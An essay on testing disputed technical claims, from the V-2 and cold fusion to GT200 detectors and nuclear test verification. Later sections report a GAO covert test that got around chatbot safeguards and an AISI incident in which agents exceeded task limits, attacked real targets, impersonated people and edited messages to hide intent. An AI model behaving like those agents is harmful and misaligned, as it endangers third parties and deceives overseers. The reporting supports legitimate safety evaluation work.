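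American experts took longer than their British counterparts to recognise that a uranium bomb was feasible, because most of their work was on uranium as a power source. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American programme, recounts that the science administrator Vannevar Bush was disappointed with the National Academy of Sciences' July 1941 report on uranium. A draft of Britain's MAUD report reached him a few days later. By 6 November, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) had advised that explosive fission might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years.

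### The V-2 rocket

In 1943 agents, prisoners and aerial photographs pointed to a long-range rocket at Peenemünde, a German research station on the Baltic coast. British experts struggled to believe in it. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, describes an army paper of April 1943 in which a rocket 95 feet long would be fired from a projector about 100 yards long. The paper seems to assume a solid fuel without saying so, which meant that readers could not question the assumption.

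Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, based his case against the rocket on the same assumption. As Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reconstructs his argument, take-off would need enormous thrust, which only a huge charge of solid fuel could supply. The rocket would therefore be very large and need a conspicuous launcher, which reconnaissance aircraft should have seen. The later steps follow reasonably well from the claim about fuel, but that claim described only the rockets British engineers knew.

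The physics left more room. Conservation of momentum gives the speed a rocket can gain, leaving out gravity and air resistance:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after burning)

The real V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons at launch and burned about nine tons of alcohol and liquid oxygen, so by this formula it could gain about 1.2 times its exhaust speed. The formula does not give the exhaust speed or the weight of the tanks and engine. Experts based those numbers on their experience with cordite, a solid explosive, and concluded that the rocket would have to be enormous.

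At a meeting of ministers and advisers on 29 June, Cherwell suggested that the story was a hoax to hide some other weapon, perhaps a flying bomb. He thought it suspicious that the Germans had left rocket-like objects uncamouflaged in the open. Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the investigation, replied that it would be absurd to stage a hoax likely to draw bombers to a valuable research station. R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, confirmed that Peenemünde was one of Germany's two most important experimental stations.

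Jones had begun with what the Germans were doing and did not ask first what British engineers could build. In Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943), a report dated three days before the meeting, he compared the accounts of agents and prisoners with the photographs and ruled out planted evidence. He also put the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons, three to six times the true figure. The evidence from Germany could show that a rocket existed, but to estimate its weight he needed to know the fuel. (Historians should treat Jones's own story with some care. Goodchild (2013), in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*, warns that the history of this work has relied almost entirely on his memories.)

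Late that summer Isaac Lubbock, a British fuel expert, visited the United States and learned of liquid rocket fuels and of a pump that forced them into the engine. The pump replaced the heavy bottles of compressed air that British designers had expected to need. Within days of his return he had sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket about the size of the one in the photographs. Ten of the eleven members of an expert committee then agreed that such a rocket could carry a warhead of one to five tons 200 miles. The experts could have found the idea in published work, because the American engineer Robert Goddard had launched a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 and published a paper on the subject in 1936.

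Before that vote, Sandys (1943), in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, had stated the assumption openly, saying that a range of 200 miles was quite possible if the Germans had a powerful new fuel. In October Cherwell still predicted that the rocket would prove to be "a mare's nest". He was arguing against a sixty-ton rocket that did not exist. Those who believed in the rocket had got its weight wrong, which made their case easier to attack. The first V-2 hit London in September 1944.

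In *The Mare's Nest*, a review in the CIA's journal, Walker (1967) blames Cherwell's jealousy of Sandys. That may explain why Cherwell held out so long, but experts who had no quarrel with Sandys had also assumed the propellant was cordite. Walker quotes a better explanation from Jones, who described the prejudice that "as we have not done something, it is impossible or foolish".

### The hafnium weapon

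A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus stuck in a high-energy state. One isomer of hafnium stores 2.45 million electronvolts in each nucleus and releases the energy slowly, with a half-life of 31 years. If someone could release it all at once, a gram of the isomer would yield far more energy than a gram of chemical explosive.

In 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues reported a possible trigger after aiming a dental X-ray machine at less than a microgram of the hafnium isomer. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), they counted a few per cent more gamma rays than usual at two energies, an excess of less than three standard deviations. Other physicists soon pointed out that, to produce this excess, the nuclei would have to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily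 than nuclear theory predicted, though they left open a small chance that the atom's electrons were somehow helping.

Peter Zimmerman, a government science adviser on arms control, thought a hafnium bomb impossible but feared repeating a famous mistake. In 1939 Admiral Stanford Hooper had turned away the physicist Enrico Fermi, who wanted the US Navy to pay for research on uranium explosives. Zimmerman recalls in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb* that he therefore consulted JASON, a group of leading scientists who advise the American government. He asked whether Collins had shown that X-rays speed up the decay, whether the proposed mechanism fit known physics, and whether anyone could, within 20 years, make useful amounts of the isomer or release its energy nearly all at once. JASON answered no to each question. It added that radiation from the isomer's normal decay would set off any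 bomb too early, causing it to fizzle.

JASON also proposed a better experiment, and physicists from three national laboratories carried it out at Argonne, near Chicago. Their X-ray source was more than 100,000 times as intense as the dental machine, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001). The physicists found no faster decay. Collins objected that aluminium in the target had blocked the low-energy X-rays that mattered. They removed the aluminium, repeated the test in 2002 and again found no effect. Argonne National Laboratory put the new limits four to five orders of magnitude below the published claims. Collins then said that the new target held too little hafnium. He had meanwhile reported a stronger signal using a large X-ray source in Japan.

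Even if Collins was right about the trigger, a hafnium engine would consume more energy than it produced. His results from Japan implied that only about one X-ray absorption in 600 set off a decay. Six hundred X-ray photons of 10,000 electronvolts each carry 6 MeV, more than twice the 2.45 MeV that a decay releases. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, allowed for other losses and estimated that triggering each decay would take 16 MeV. A bomb would need each decay to trigger others, and Herrmannsfeldt calculated that too much of the gamma rays' energy would be lost for a chain reaction to continue.

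DARPA carried on after both Argonne experiments and, at the end of 2002, set up a panel to study how to manufacture the isomer in quantity. Herrmannsfeldt, who was on the panel, begged its chairman to invite the Argonne team as well as Collins to the first meeting. The chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive". Zimmerman recalls that supporters of the programme pointed to Russian interest in isomers. The officials who put isomer weapons on the export control list noted that physicists had gone from discovering fission to Hiroshima in under seven years. In effect, they were using Hooper's mistake as a reason to believe in isomer weapons.

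DARPA had budgeted $30 million over two years for isomer research and cut that roughly in half in spring 2004. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) reports that both Armed Services Committees in Congress then refused its request for another $4 million. Members of the House committee were especially sceptical of research into producing the isomer before anyone had shown that it could be triggered. DARPA's initial interest was defensible, since a real trigger would have mattered a great deal and a good test was affordable, but it was a mistake to plan production after the test had failed.

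By 2008, measured limits had further weakened the case for storing energy in nuclear isomers. In *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*, Hartouni (2008) included the energy needed to make the X-rays and found that an X-ray trigger would return at most about 1/100,000 of the energy put in.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. At the US energy secretary's request, the Energy Research Advisory Board reviewed the claim in *Cold Fusion Research* (1989).

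The panel based its best argument only on the reported heat and the known energy of a fusion reaction. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always release between 3 and 4 MeV, along with either a neutron or a proton. One watt of heat is about 6 × 10¹² MeV per second, so it requires well over a trillion reactions per second, about half of them producing a neutron. Pons and Fleischmann had reported a billion times too few neutrons. Some supporters suggested that the metal electrode absorbed the energy directly as heat, but this did not explain why so little helium or tritium, the products of fusion, had been found.

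The panel did not declare cold fusion impossible. Even supporters of cold fusion said the experiments worked only sometimes, for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failed test as one of the times the experiment didn't work. The panel opposed a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments.

Supporters of cold fusion revised their claim in 2004, saying that fusion inside the metal made helium-4 and heat but no strong radiation. In ordinary deuterium fusion, only about one reaction in ten million makes helium-4. Eighteen scientists reviewed the evidence for the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004). They split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power, but two-thirds of those who assessed the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive, and only one was convinced. The supporters had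 reported helium in five of sixteen heat-producing cells, at levels so close to the background that it could have come from air leaking in. Most reviewers noted that the effect had not grown in over a decade of work.

As with remote viewing, reviewers of cold fusion could accept an odd measurement but reject the explanation. Nearly all of them wanted agencies to consider well-designed proposals, and none wanted a dedicated federal programme. This was a sensible way to treat a claim that is very unlikely but would be hugely valuable if true. The physicist Steven Koonin, who served on the 1989 panel and later led JASON's hafnium review, told Physics Today (2004) that nobody was smart enough to call cold fusion absolutely impossible, but that such claims needed a very high standard of proof.

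### Physical law and engineering habit

Cherwell said the V-2 was hard to believe and Koonin said the same of cold fusion, but Koonin's judgment deserved far more weight. The V-2 could work if the experts were wrong only about the fuel, whereas cold fusion required the measured proportions of fusion products to change by many orders of magnitude inside a piece of metal, and millions of electronvolts per reaction to turn into heat without the expected radiation.

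The size of the discrepancy helps distinguish the two kinds of objection. Frisch and Peierls were wrong about the critical mass by a factor of about 80, and Jones about the rocket's weight by a factor of three to six. Competent people make errors of that size when they lack a measurement. The hafnium claim conflicted with theory by a factor of a million and the first cold fusion claim by a factor of a billion, and better engineering rarely closes gaps that large.

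A correct objection from physics can mislead if people apply it too widely. Physicists were right that a bomb of natural uranium would not work, but the Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium, which their objection did not cover. An official who hears that something is impossible should therefore ask the expert which arrangement the objection excludes and which assumption would have to be false for the claim to be true. For the German long-range rocket in April 1943, that assumption was that it used solid fuel, and the next step would have been to find out whether anyone had tried another kind.

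### DARPA's feasibility tools

DARPA is now paying for software to do some of this questioning. DARPA's *Scientific Feasibility* describes a programme, SciFy, that aims to break a technical claim into parts and check each by automated reasoning. SciFy is meant to spot both false alarms and real breakthroughs by foreign rivals.

Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* gives the example of a country that claims to have invented self-repairing armour. The armour has to stay solid in both the jungle and the Arctic, so the claim fails if published data or a simulation shows that the material melts on a hot day. Farscape, a system from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, uses several AI agents that gather evidence, rank it by importance and each reach a verdict, and then combines their verdicts into a rating.

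DARPA tests the tools in three rounds, on materials science, AI and quantum computing. In the first round, the teams' tools had 48 hours to assess a set of claims, and DARPA compared their results with those of human experts. All the teams met the goal of "moderate" agreement. Clayton Kerce of the Georgia Tech team recalled that the experts changed their own assessments 19% of the time after seeing the AI analysis. They may have done so because the tools found things they had missed or because the analysis was persuasive, and only later events can show which.

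Agreement with experts is a poor target for a tool when the experts share an untested assumption. A tool that matched most British rocket specialists in early 1943 would have assumed, as they did, that the fuel was cordite. SciFy would be better used to expose such assumptions, since a tool that has to list every step of an argument will state which fuel it assumes. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three groups seek to automate how to assess enabling technologies* reports that the programme also aims to produce large sets of labelled claims for testing. Old disputes would make good test material because their answers are known, provided the tool is given only the evidence available at the time.

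### What "impossible" means for AI

Most disputed claims about AI do not violate any physical law. If people can do a task, physics does not forbid a machine from doing it, so an expert who says a model cannot do it is usually describing the limits of current models or familiar methods. The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described was a real obstacle to programs that search through every possibility, but it was less of an obstacle to programs that learn which possibilities to ignore.

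Mathematics can rule out some claims. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine trying a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, so an assessor can reject a claim that a model broke the cipher by trying every key. The assessor cannot reject a claim that the model read the messages, because it may have stolen the key or found a flaw in the software. The early calculations about natural uranium also ruled out only one route.

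A test score applies to one model, with one set of tools, on one date, so it goes out of date much faster than a physical measurement such as the hafnium isomer's half-life, which is 31 years in any laboratory. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. People could solve all of them, and the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The March scores would have supported an expert who said then that AI could not do this, but he would have been wrong within eight months. Even in November, an assessor who used only the standard setup would have underestimated what the model could do on the test by almost 30 percentage points.

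The lack of physical limits also makes false claims harder to dismiss. Herrmannsfeldt could show on paper that a hafnium engine would lose energy, but no such calculation can refute a company's claim that its next model will do a year's research in a week. Assessors of existing models, however, can cheaply test what they are judging, as the MAUD Committee could not and as AISI did with the Astra models in Zero Energy. They therefore have no reason to accept an expert's judgment that something is impossible in place of a test.

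## Who controls the test

A test is better than an expert's opinion only if the claimant can't control the result. Suppose an inventor says his instrument finds buried pipes. If he picks the field, he may know where the pipes run. If his assistant knows, she may steer him without meaning to. If he supplies the meter, it may respond to something other than metal. And if nobody has agreed on a pass mark, he can describe finding three pipes out of ten as promising.

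An independent test removes these openings. The assessor chooses the cases, keeps the answers from everyone who operates the instrument or stands near it, brings its own measuring equipment, and decides beforehand what score would count as success. IBM's 1954 translation demonstration was not independent in this sense, because Dostert chose the sentences himself. Few real tests meet all four conditions, but one that meets only some can still settle a dispute if it removes the particular means the claimant could have used to produce a false result.

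### The oil-sniffing aircraft

In 1975 Aldo Bonassoli, a self-taught Italian inventor, and Alain de Villegas, a Belgian count, were trying to sell a system for finding oil from the air. Elf, the French state oil company, signed a contract with them in 1976 and paid them several hundred million francs. TIME's *France* (1984) reported that the system had two parts, code-named Delta and Omega, which were supposed to detect undersea oil from as high as 21,000 feet.

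Elf had an honest reason for secrecy. It wanted to use the device to find oil from an aeroplane and buy drilling rights before its rivals learned of it. French officials also hoped that the device might detect submarines. Elf and the officials therefore told very few people, and the inventors let nobody look inside the machines. This kept out physicists, who would have asked what kind of signal could pass through kilometres of water and rock and return an image. Elf's chairman, Pierre Guillaumat, knew many people qualified to raise that question because he had run France's atomic energy agency.

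Elf tested the devices by flying them over fields it had already explored. But its staff gave Bonassoli the earlier studies of those fields before the flights, and the devices' results then matched the studies. The managers took the match as confirmation, although a fraud with the same studies could also have produced it. When the devices failed, Bonassoli said they were too accurate and needed more development.

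Albin Chalandon, who succeeded Guillaumat, at first supported the project, but then he went through the files and found no usable results. In May 1979 he sent Jules Horowitz, the head of research at the atomic energy agency, to examine Omega, which Bonassoli said could show objects on the other side of a wall. Horowitz bent a metal ruler and placed it behind the wall, but Omega's screen showed a straight ruler.

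The test worked because Horowitz chose the object and was the only person who knew its shape. He did not need to understand Omega or open it, so the inventors could have passed without revealing their secret. Elf could have run the same test in 1976 with only a ruler. Its fear of leaks was a reason to limit how many people saw the device, but one trusted physicist would have been enough. The public learned of the affair only at the end of 1983, and the French government published its own account the next month in the Premier ministre's *Livre blanc sur l'affaire dite des "avions renifleurs"* (1984).

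### Thailand's test of the GT200

A British company, Global Technical, sold the GT200, a handheld device with a swivelling antenna, as a detector of explosives and drugs. Thai security forces used it against insurgents in the south of the country and credited it with many finds. Thai PBS World's *GT200* dates the first serious doubts to late 2009, when the device missed a car bomb that killed one person in Narathiwat province and, two weeks later, another bomb in Yala. In January 2010 the British government warned other countries that the device did not work.

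The finds were poor evidence because soldiers tend to point a detector at places they already suspect, so some of their searches would have turned up explosives whatever the antenna did. The Thai science ministry appointed a panel to run a blind test. The panel hid an explosive in one of four boxes, and the operators pointed the GT200 at all four. Prime Minister Abhisit Vejjajiva announced that the device had found the right box in four of 20 trials (Reuters, *THAILAND*, 2010).

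A person who simply guesses has a 1 in 4 chance of being right in each trial and so will average five correct answers in 20. The probability of exactly *k* correct guesses is

P(k) = [20! ÷ (k! × (20 − k)!)] × (1/4)ᵏ × (3/4)²⁰⁻ᵏ

The formula gives a 0.3% chance of no correct guesses, 2.1% of one, 6.7% of two and 13.4% of three, for a total of 22.5%. Someone guessing would therefore get at least four right about 77% of the time.

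Human Rights Watch (2010) noted that the GT200's 20% success rate, four correct answers in 20 trials, was lower than the 25% expected from chance. That shortfall means little, because guessing produces four or fewer correct answers about 41% of the time. The stronger evidence against the GT200 is that a detector that was right half the time would score four or fewer in only 0.6% of such tests. Twenty trials can't rule out a device that is right 30% of the time, which would score that low in about 24% of tests, but such a device would be too unreliable to use in bomb searches.

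The same arithmetic shows where to set a pass mark. Someone guessing will get at least six answers right 38% of the time, at least eight 10% of the time and at least nine only 4% of the time, so nine would be a reasonable minimum. If the two sides debate the number after seeing the results, a supporter can always argue that six was impressive.

Abhisit stopped further purchases, but the security forces kept using the detectors they had. The Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reported that some troops feared for their safety because their commanders relied on the readings. The security forces had also used the detectors to detain large numbers of alleged insurgents, so Human Rights Watch called on the government to stop using them to make arrests.

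The Thai results could still be blamed on operators using the device badly. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) describes a Mexican test that answered this objection by using certified operators. The test was double-blind, so the supervisors did not know where the target was either and could not give it away. The target, which included more than 1,600 amphetamine pills, was in one of eight boxes. The operators found it in 3 of 20 attempts, and someone guessing would do at least that well about 46% of the time.

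### Huemul and the T-3 tokamak

Tests with boxes and rulers work when the assessor can create a case with a known answer. In physics, disputes are often about a quantity that nobody knows beforehand, such as the temperature inside a machine, and then it matters whose instrument measures it.

In March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, had done the work in a laboratory on Huemul, an island in a Patagonian lake. Richter ran the experiments, chose the instruments and interpreted the readings, and Perón had no one else on the island who could check them. By 1952 officials had grown suspicious, and the government sent a commission that included José Balseiro, a physicist it had called back from England.

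Balseiro first compared the temperature that fusion requires, tens of millions of degrees, with what Richter's equipment could reach. Richter was heating gas with an electric arc, which would fall short by a factor of at least several hundred. The commission's own radiation detectors also registered nothing unusual when Richter ran the apparatus. Richter believed that his instruments had picked up signs of fusion, but a powerful electric discharge can disturb nearby electronics and produce a signal without any nuclear reaction. Two other physicists reviewed the commission's findings and agreed, and the government closed the project before the end of the year.

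An independent instrument can also confirm a true claim that experts doubt. In 1968 Lev Artsimovich's group in Moscow reported that the electrons in its T-3 tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds hot gas in place with magnetic fields, had reached about ten million degrees, far hotter than in comparable Western experiments. Many Western physicists doubted the figure because the Soviet group had inferred it from the total energy of the gas, and a small number of extremely fast electrons could have raised that total while the rest stayed much cooler.

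Artsimovich invited a team from the British fusion laboratory at Culham to measure the temperature itself. In 1969 its members took a laser and several tons of other equipment to Moscow. They fired the laser into the gas and recorded the light that bounced off the electrons. An electron moving towards the observer shifts the light towards blue, and one moving away shifts it towards red, so a hotter gas spreads the colours more widely:

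spread in wavelength ∝ √temperature

At ten million degrees, an electron's typical speed in any one direction is about 4% of the speed of light, which spreads the scattered light into a wide, easily measured band of colour. A few very fast electrons in a cool gas would have given a narrow band with a faint tail. The British found the wide band and confirmed the Soviet temperatures. They published the result in *Nature* that November, and within months Princeton had converted its largest fusion machine into a tokamak.

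The Soviet physicists still ran T-3 and could choose its best settings. This did not compromise the test, because the claim was about the most the machine could achieve, and they had no way to alter the British instrument's readings. An outside team that had only read Soviet instruments would have learned very little, however long it stayed in Moscow.

### Access to AI models by agreement

Artsimovich could have kept the British out, and an AI company can likewise refuse to let a government test its unreleased models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have no legal power to demand these models, so they test them only with the developer's consent. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described them as covering pre-release evaluations and other research. CAISI already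 had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, so the new ones brought the total to five developers. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May.

A state evaluator that relies on companies' consent can lose access when the companies' own government interferes. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) their new models until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a senior official told Politico this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The request came just after the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol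 and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as AISI's second setback that month. By 11 October the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI lost access for weeks during a period of rapid releases, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests.

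Once a company has let an assessor in, the assessor has more control over some test conditions than others. It can write its own tasks and keep the answers private, as AISI does with its ranges. It has less control over the instruments, because a closed model usually runs on the developer's computers. The assessor therefore relies on the developer to supply the same version that it will release and not to study the questions that pass through its servers. What the assessor can find also depends on how long the developer allows for testing and what it says about how it built the model.

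The pass mark is often the weakest part of a test. AISI designed Zero Energy and scored the attempts, but OpenAI had written the definition of "Critical" used to judge the result. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it released neither the document nor the measures that testers would use (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials may well have fixed their thresholds in advance, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

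All of this is still much better than a company testing its own products. Anthropic's engineers wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". They explained that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. If the person who built the tests works for the claimant, the claimant has chosen the cases, the instruments and usually the pass mark.

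### Testing without safeguards

A state tester has to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do at its best, for the same reason that the British wanted T-3 at full power. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that developers may give CAISI models with reduced or absent safeguards for this purpose.

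This kind of access is dangerous to hand out because a stolen login for a model without safeguards could be as useful to a criminal as to a tester. RUSI, a British defence research institute, consulted 39 experts on how to give outside evaluators access securely (RUSI, 2026). It found no common framework for granting or withdrawing access and no standard way of managing logins, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. An evaluator that gets less access than it requested will therefore find it hard to tell whether the developer has a good security reason or is using security as an excuse.

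### The covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

To find out whether safeguards protect the public, an assessor needs to use the same product as everyone else, without the company knowing. In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and sought help with planning a terrorist attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) summarises the results, which the GAO published in November without the prompts or the dangerous details.

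All four chatbots at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. The GAO's staff still got around the safeguards of all four and obtained harmful information, which outside experts confirmed was largely workable. One company pointed out that, of more than 300 prompts it had examined, about a third drew harmless answers, another third were refused, and the rest led the chatbot to try to steer the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of the GAO replied that his staff had still got what they were after. He was right on the question of whether the safeguards could stop a determined user. A single success counts for more there than the rate of refusals, because a safeguard that stops most requests does not protect against someone who keeps trying.

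The GAO met the conditions for independence about as fully as any AI tester has, because it needed no permission and the companies could not prepare. Its evidence was narrower than the headlines suggested. It ran one test on each chatbot, in two scenarios, which is too few to rank the companies, and Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. Workable information also doesn't necessarily provide uplift, because a determined person might have found much of it elsewhere. All four companies replied that their products had improved since the spring. That may be true, but the GAO would have to repeat the test without warning to find out.

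### AISI's incident

AISI's testers normally give a model every advantage a human attacker would have. In late July 2026, they ran seven models on a hacking task 122 times in all to compare an old cyber range with a new one. They had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block help with hacking, and left the models connected to the open internet so they could download tools.

In ten of the runs, the AI agents targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) lists 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI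 found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

Nobody had told the agents either to deceive anyone or not to. The testers had also made mistakes in some prompts, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended limits. These mistakes explain only part of the behaviour, since agents did similar things in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

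Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Unlike the GT200 trials, the runs were not separate from one another, so these figures can't be read as rates of 21% and 3%. One agent left accounts, files and public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used them. By giving the agents internet access, AISI lost some control over the conditions of its test.

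The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised in August and could resume most of its testing. It had tightened its control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and revised how it designs tests and their environments. The NCSC helped with the work.

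AISI was by then investigating itself, so it had the same conflict of interest as any claimant. In August it said it planned to bring in METR, an independent AI evaluator, for a review. In October AISI (2026) published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had ignored its limits, and Anthropic carried out a separate one. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, because its model would look better if the test's design was at fault than if the agent's behaviour was.

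Other testers had similar trouble. CyberScoop reported that on 29 July, a configuration error in a test by the company Irregular let OpenAI's models reach the internet, where they broke into a real site that they treated as part of the exercise. In October, agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff but reached no private data, according to the group's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026).

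An assessor that cuts the internet connection to remedy this may miss a capability that a criminal would find. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. AISI chose a middle course, with fine-grained network controls and a rule that testers must justify internet access each time. That seems right to me only in the sense that any assessor would accept it, because testers keep the tools that matter and give up the ones they can't supervise.

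OpenAI responded by reviewing how it approves outside tests of its models, including requests for internet access. This is reasonable, since a model may harm third parties during an outside test. But if OpenAI can decide which tools testers may give a model, it can also influence how capable the model appears.

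## Measuring a rival's capability from indirect signs

A hostile government will not usually let an assessor run a blind test on its equipment or bring instruments into its laboratory. The assessor has to estimate the disputed quantity from evidence visible from outside, such as a tremor, a satellite photograph or a radar track. These estimates rely on experience with the assessor's own machines, so if the rival's machines or surroundings are different, every estimate may be wrong in the same direction.

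A random error varies from one measurement to the next, too high about as often as too low, so an average removes most of it. A consistent error, which statisticians call bias, pushes every measurement the same way, and an average keeps all of it:

typical error = √(bias² + random spread² ÷ number of measurements)

Suppose a seismic station's reading of an explosion's magnitude is typically wrong by 0.3 at random, and that the local rock also makes every station read 0.4 too high. (The figures are invented.) The typical error of the average reading is 0.5 with one station, 0.401 with a hundred and 0.400 with ten thousand. Adding stations reduces the random error but not the bias, so the estimate looks more precise while remaining wrong. To find the bias, an assessor needs either a case with a known answer or a method whose errors have different causes.

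### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments meant to check the limit mainly by seismology. An explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the earth much as sound does, and seismologists work out a magnitude from the size of the waves at distant stations. They then convert the magnitude to a yield, the energy released:

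m = a + b·log₁₀(Y), so Y = 10^((m − a) ÷ b)

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists fit to past explosions of known yield. American seismologists had most of their known yields from Nevada, where common values are 3.92 and 0.81. An explosion of magnitude 6.1 then works out at

(6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, and 10^2.69 ≈ 490 kilotons

That is more than three times the limit. With the constants for the main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, which are 4.45 and 0.75, the same magnitude gives

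(6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.20, and 10^2.20 ≈ 160 kilotons

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan produced a larger seismic signal than an American one of the same size in Nevada because the upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much more of a P wave's strength. The United States had seen this effect before there was any treaty to argue about. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

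Under President Reagan, the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* supported the accusation by citing a pattern of apparently oversized tests at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site. It also complained that the Carter administration had introduced a correction in 1977 that made tests of about 300 kilotons count as legal. LONGSHOT had shown the need for such a correction in 1965, but the suspicion was natural because Carter wanted a complete test ban and the correction made the Soviets look more trustworthy.

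Evernden and Marsh (1987), a government geophysicist and a defence analyst, also objected to the accusation and stressed the geological differences between the sites. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory studied all the Soviet tests and found a pattern consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Livermore had no obvious reason to clear the Soviets, since it designs nuclear weapons and would have lost work under a test ban. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, reached the same conclusion in 1988.

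A few Soviet tests still came out above the 150-kiloton limit after the correction because of random error. If a method is accurate to within a factor of two, a test of exactly 150 kilotons can give a reading anywhere from 75 to 300, and half of such readings will be over the limit. A country that often tests close to the limit will therefore seem to break it now and then, so an assessor has to look at the whole set of readings. The accusers had failed to distinguish random error from systematic error. More tests would have reduced the effect of random error, but not the systematic error caused by the difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan.

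To address this, the treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, so that each could calibrate its estimates, but only after ratification. The Senate held back from ratifying partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so for years the United States went without the data that would have reduced those doubts. The Office of Technology Assessment also saw a weakness in the exchange, because the treaty gave the Americans no independent way to check the yields that the Soviets reported.

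In the Joint Verification Experiment, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk in September 1988, a month after Soviet scientists had measured one in Nevada. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which they lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A more powerful explosion drives the shock wave faster, so the scientists could calculate the yield from its speed. The measurement took place within metres of the bomb, so the hot mantle under Nevada could not distort it.

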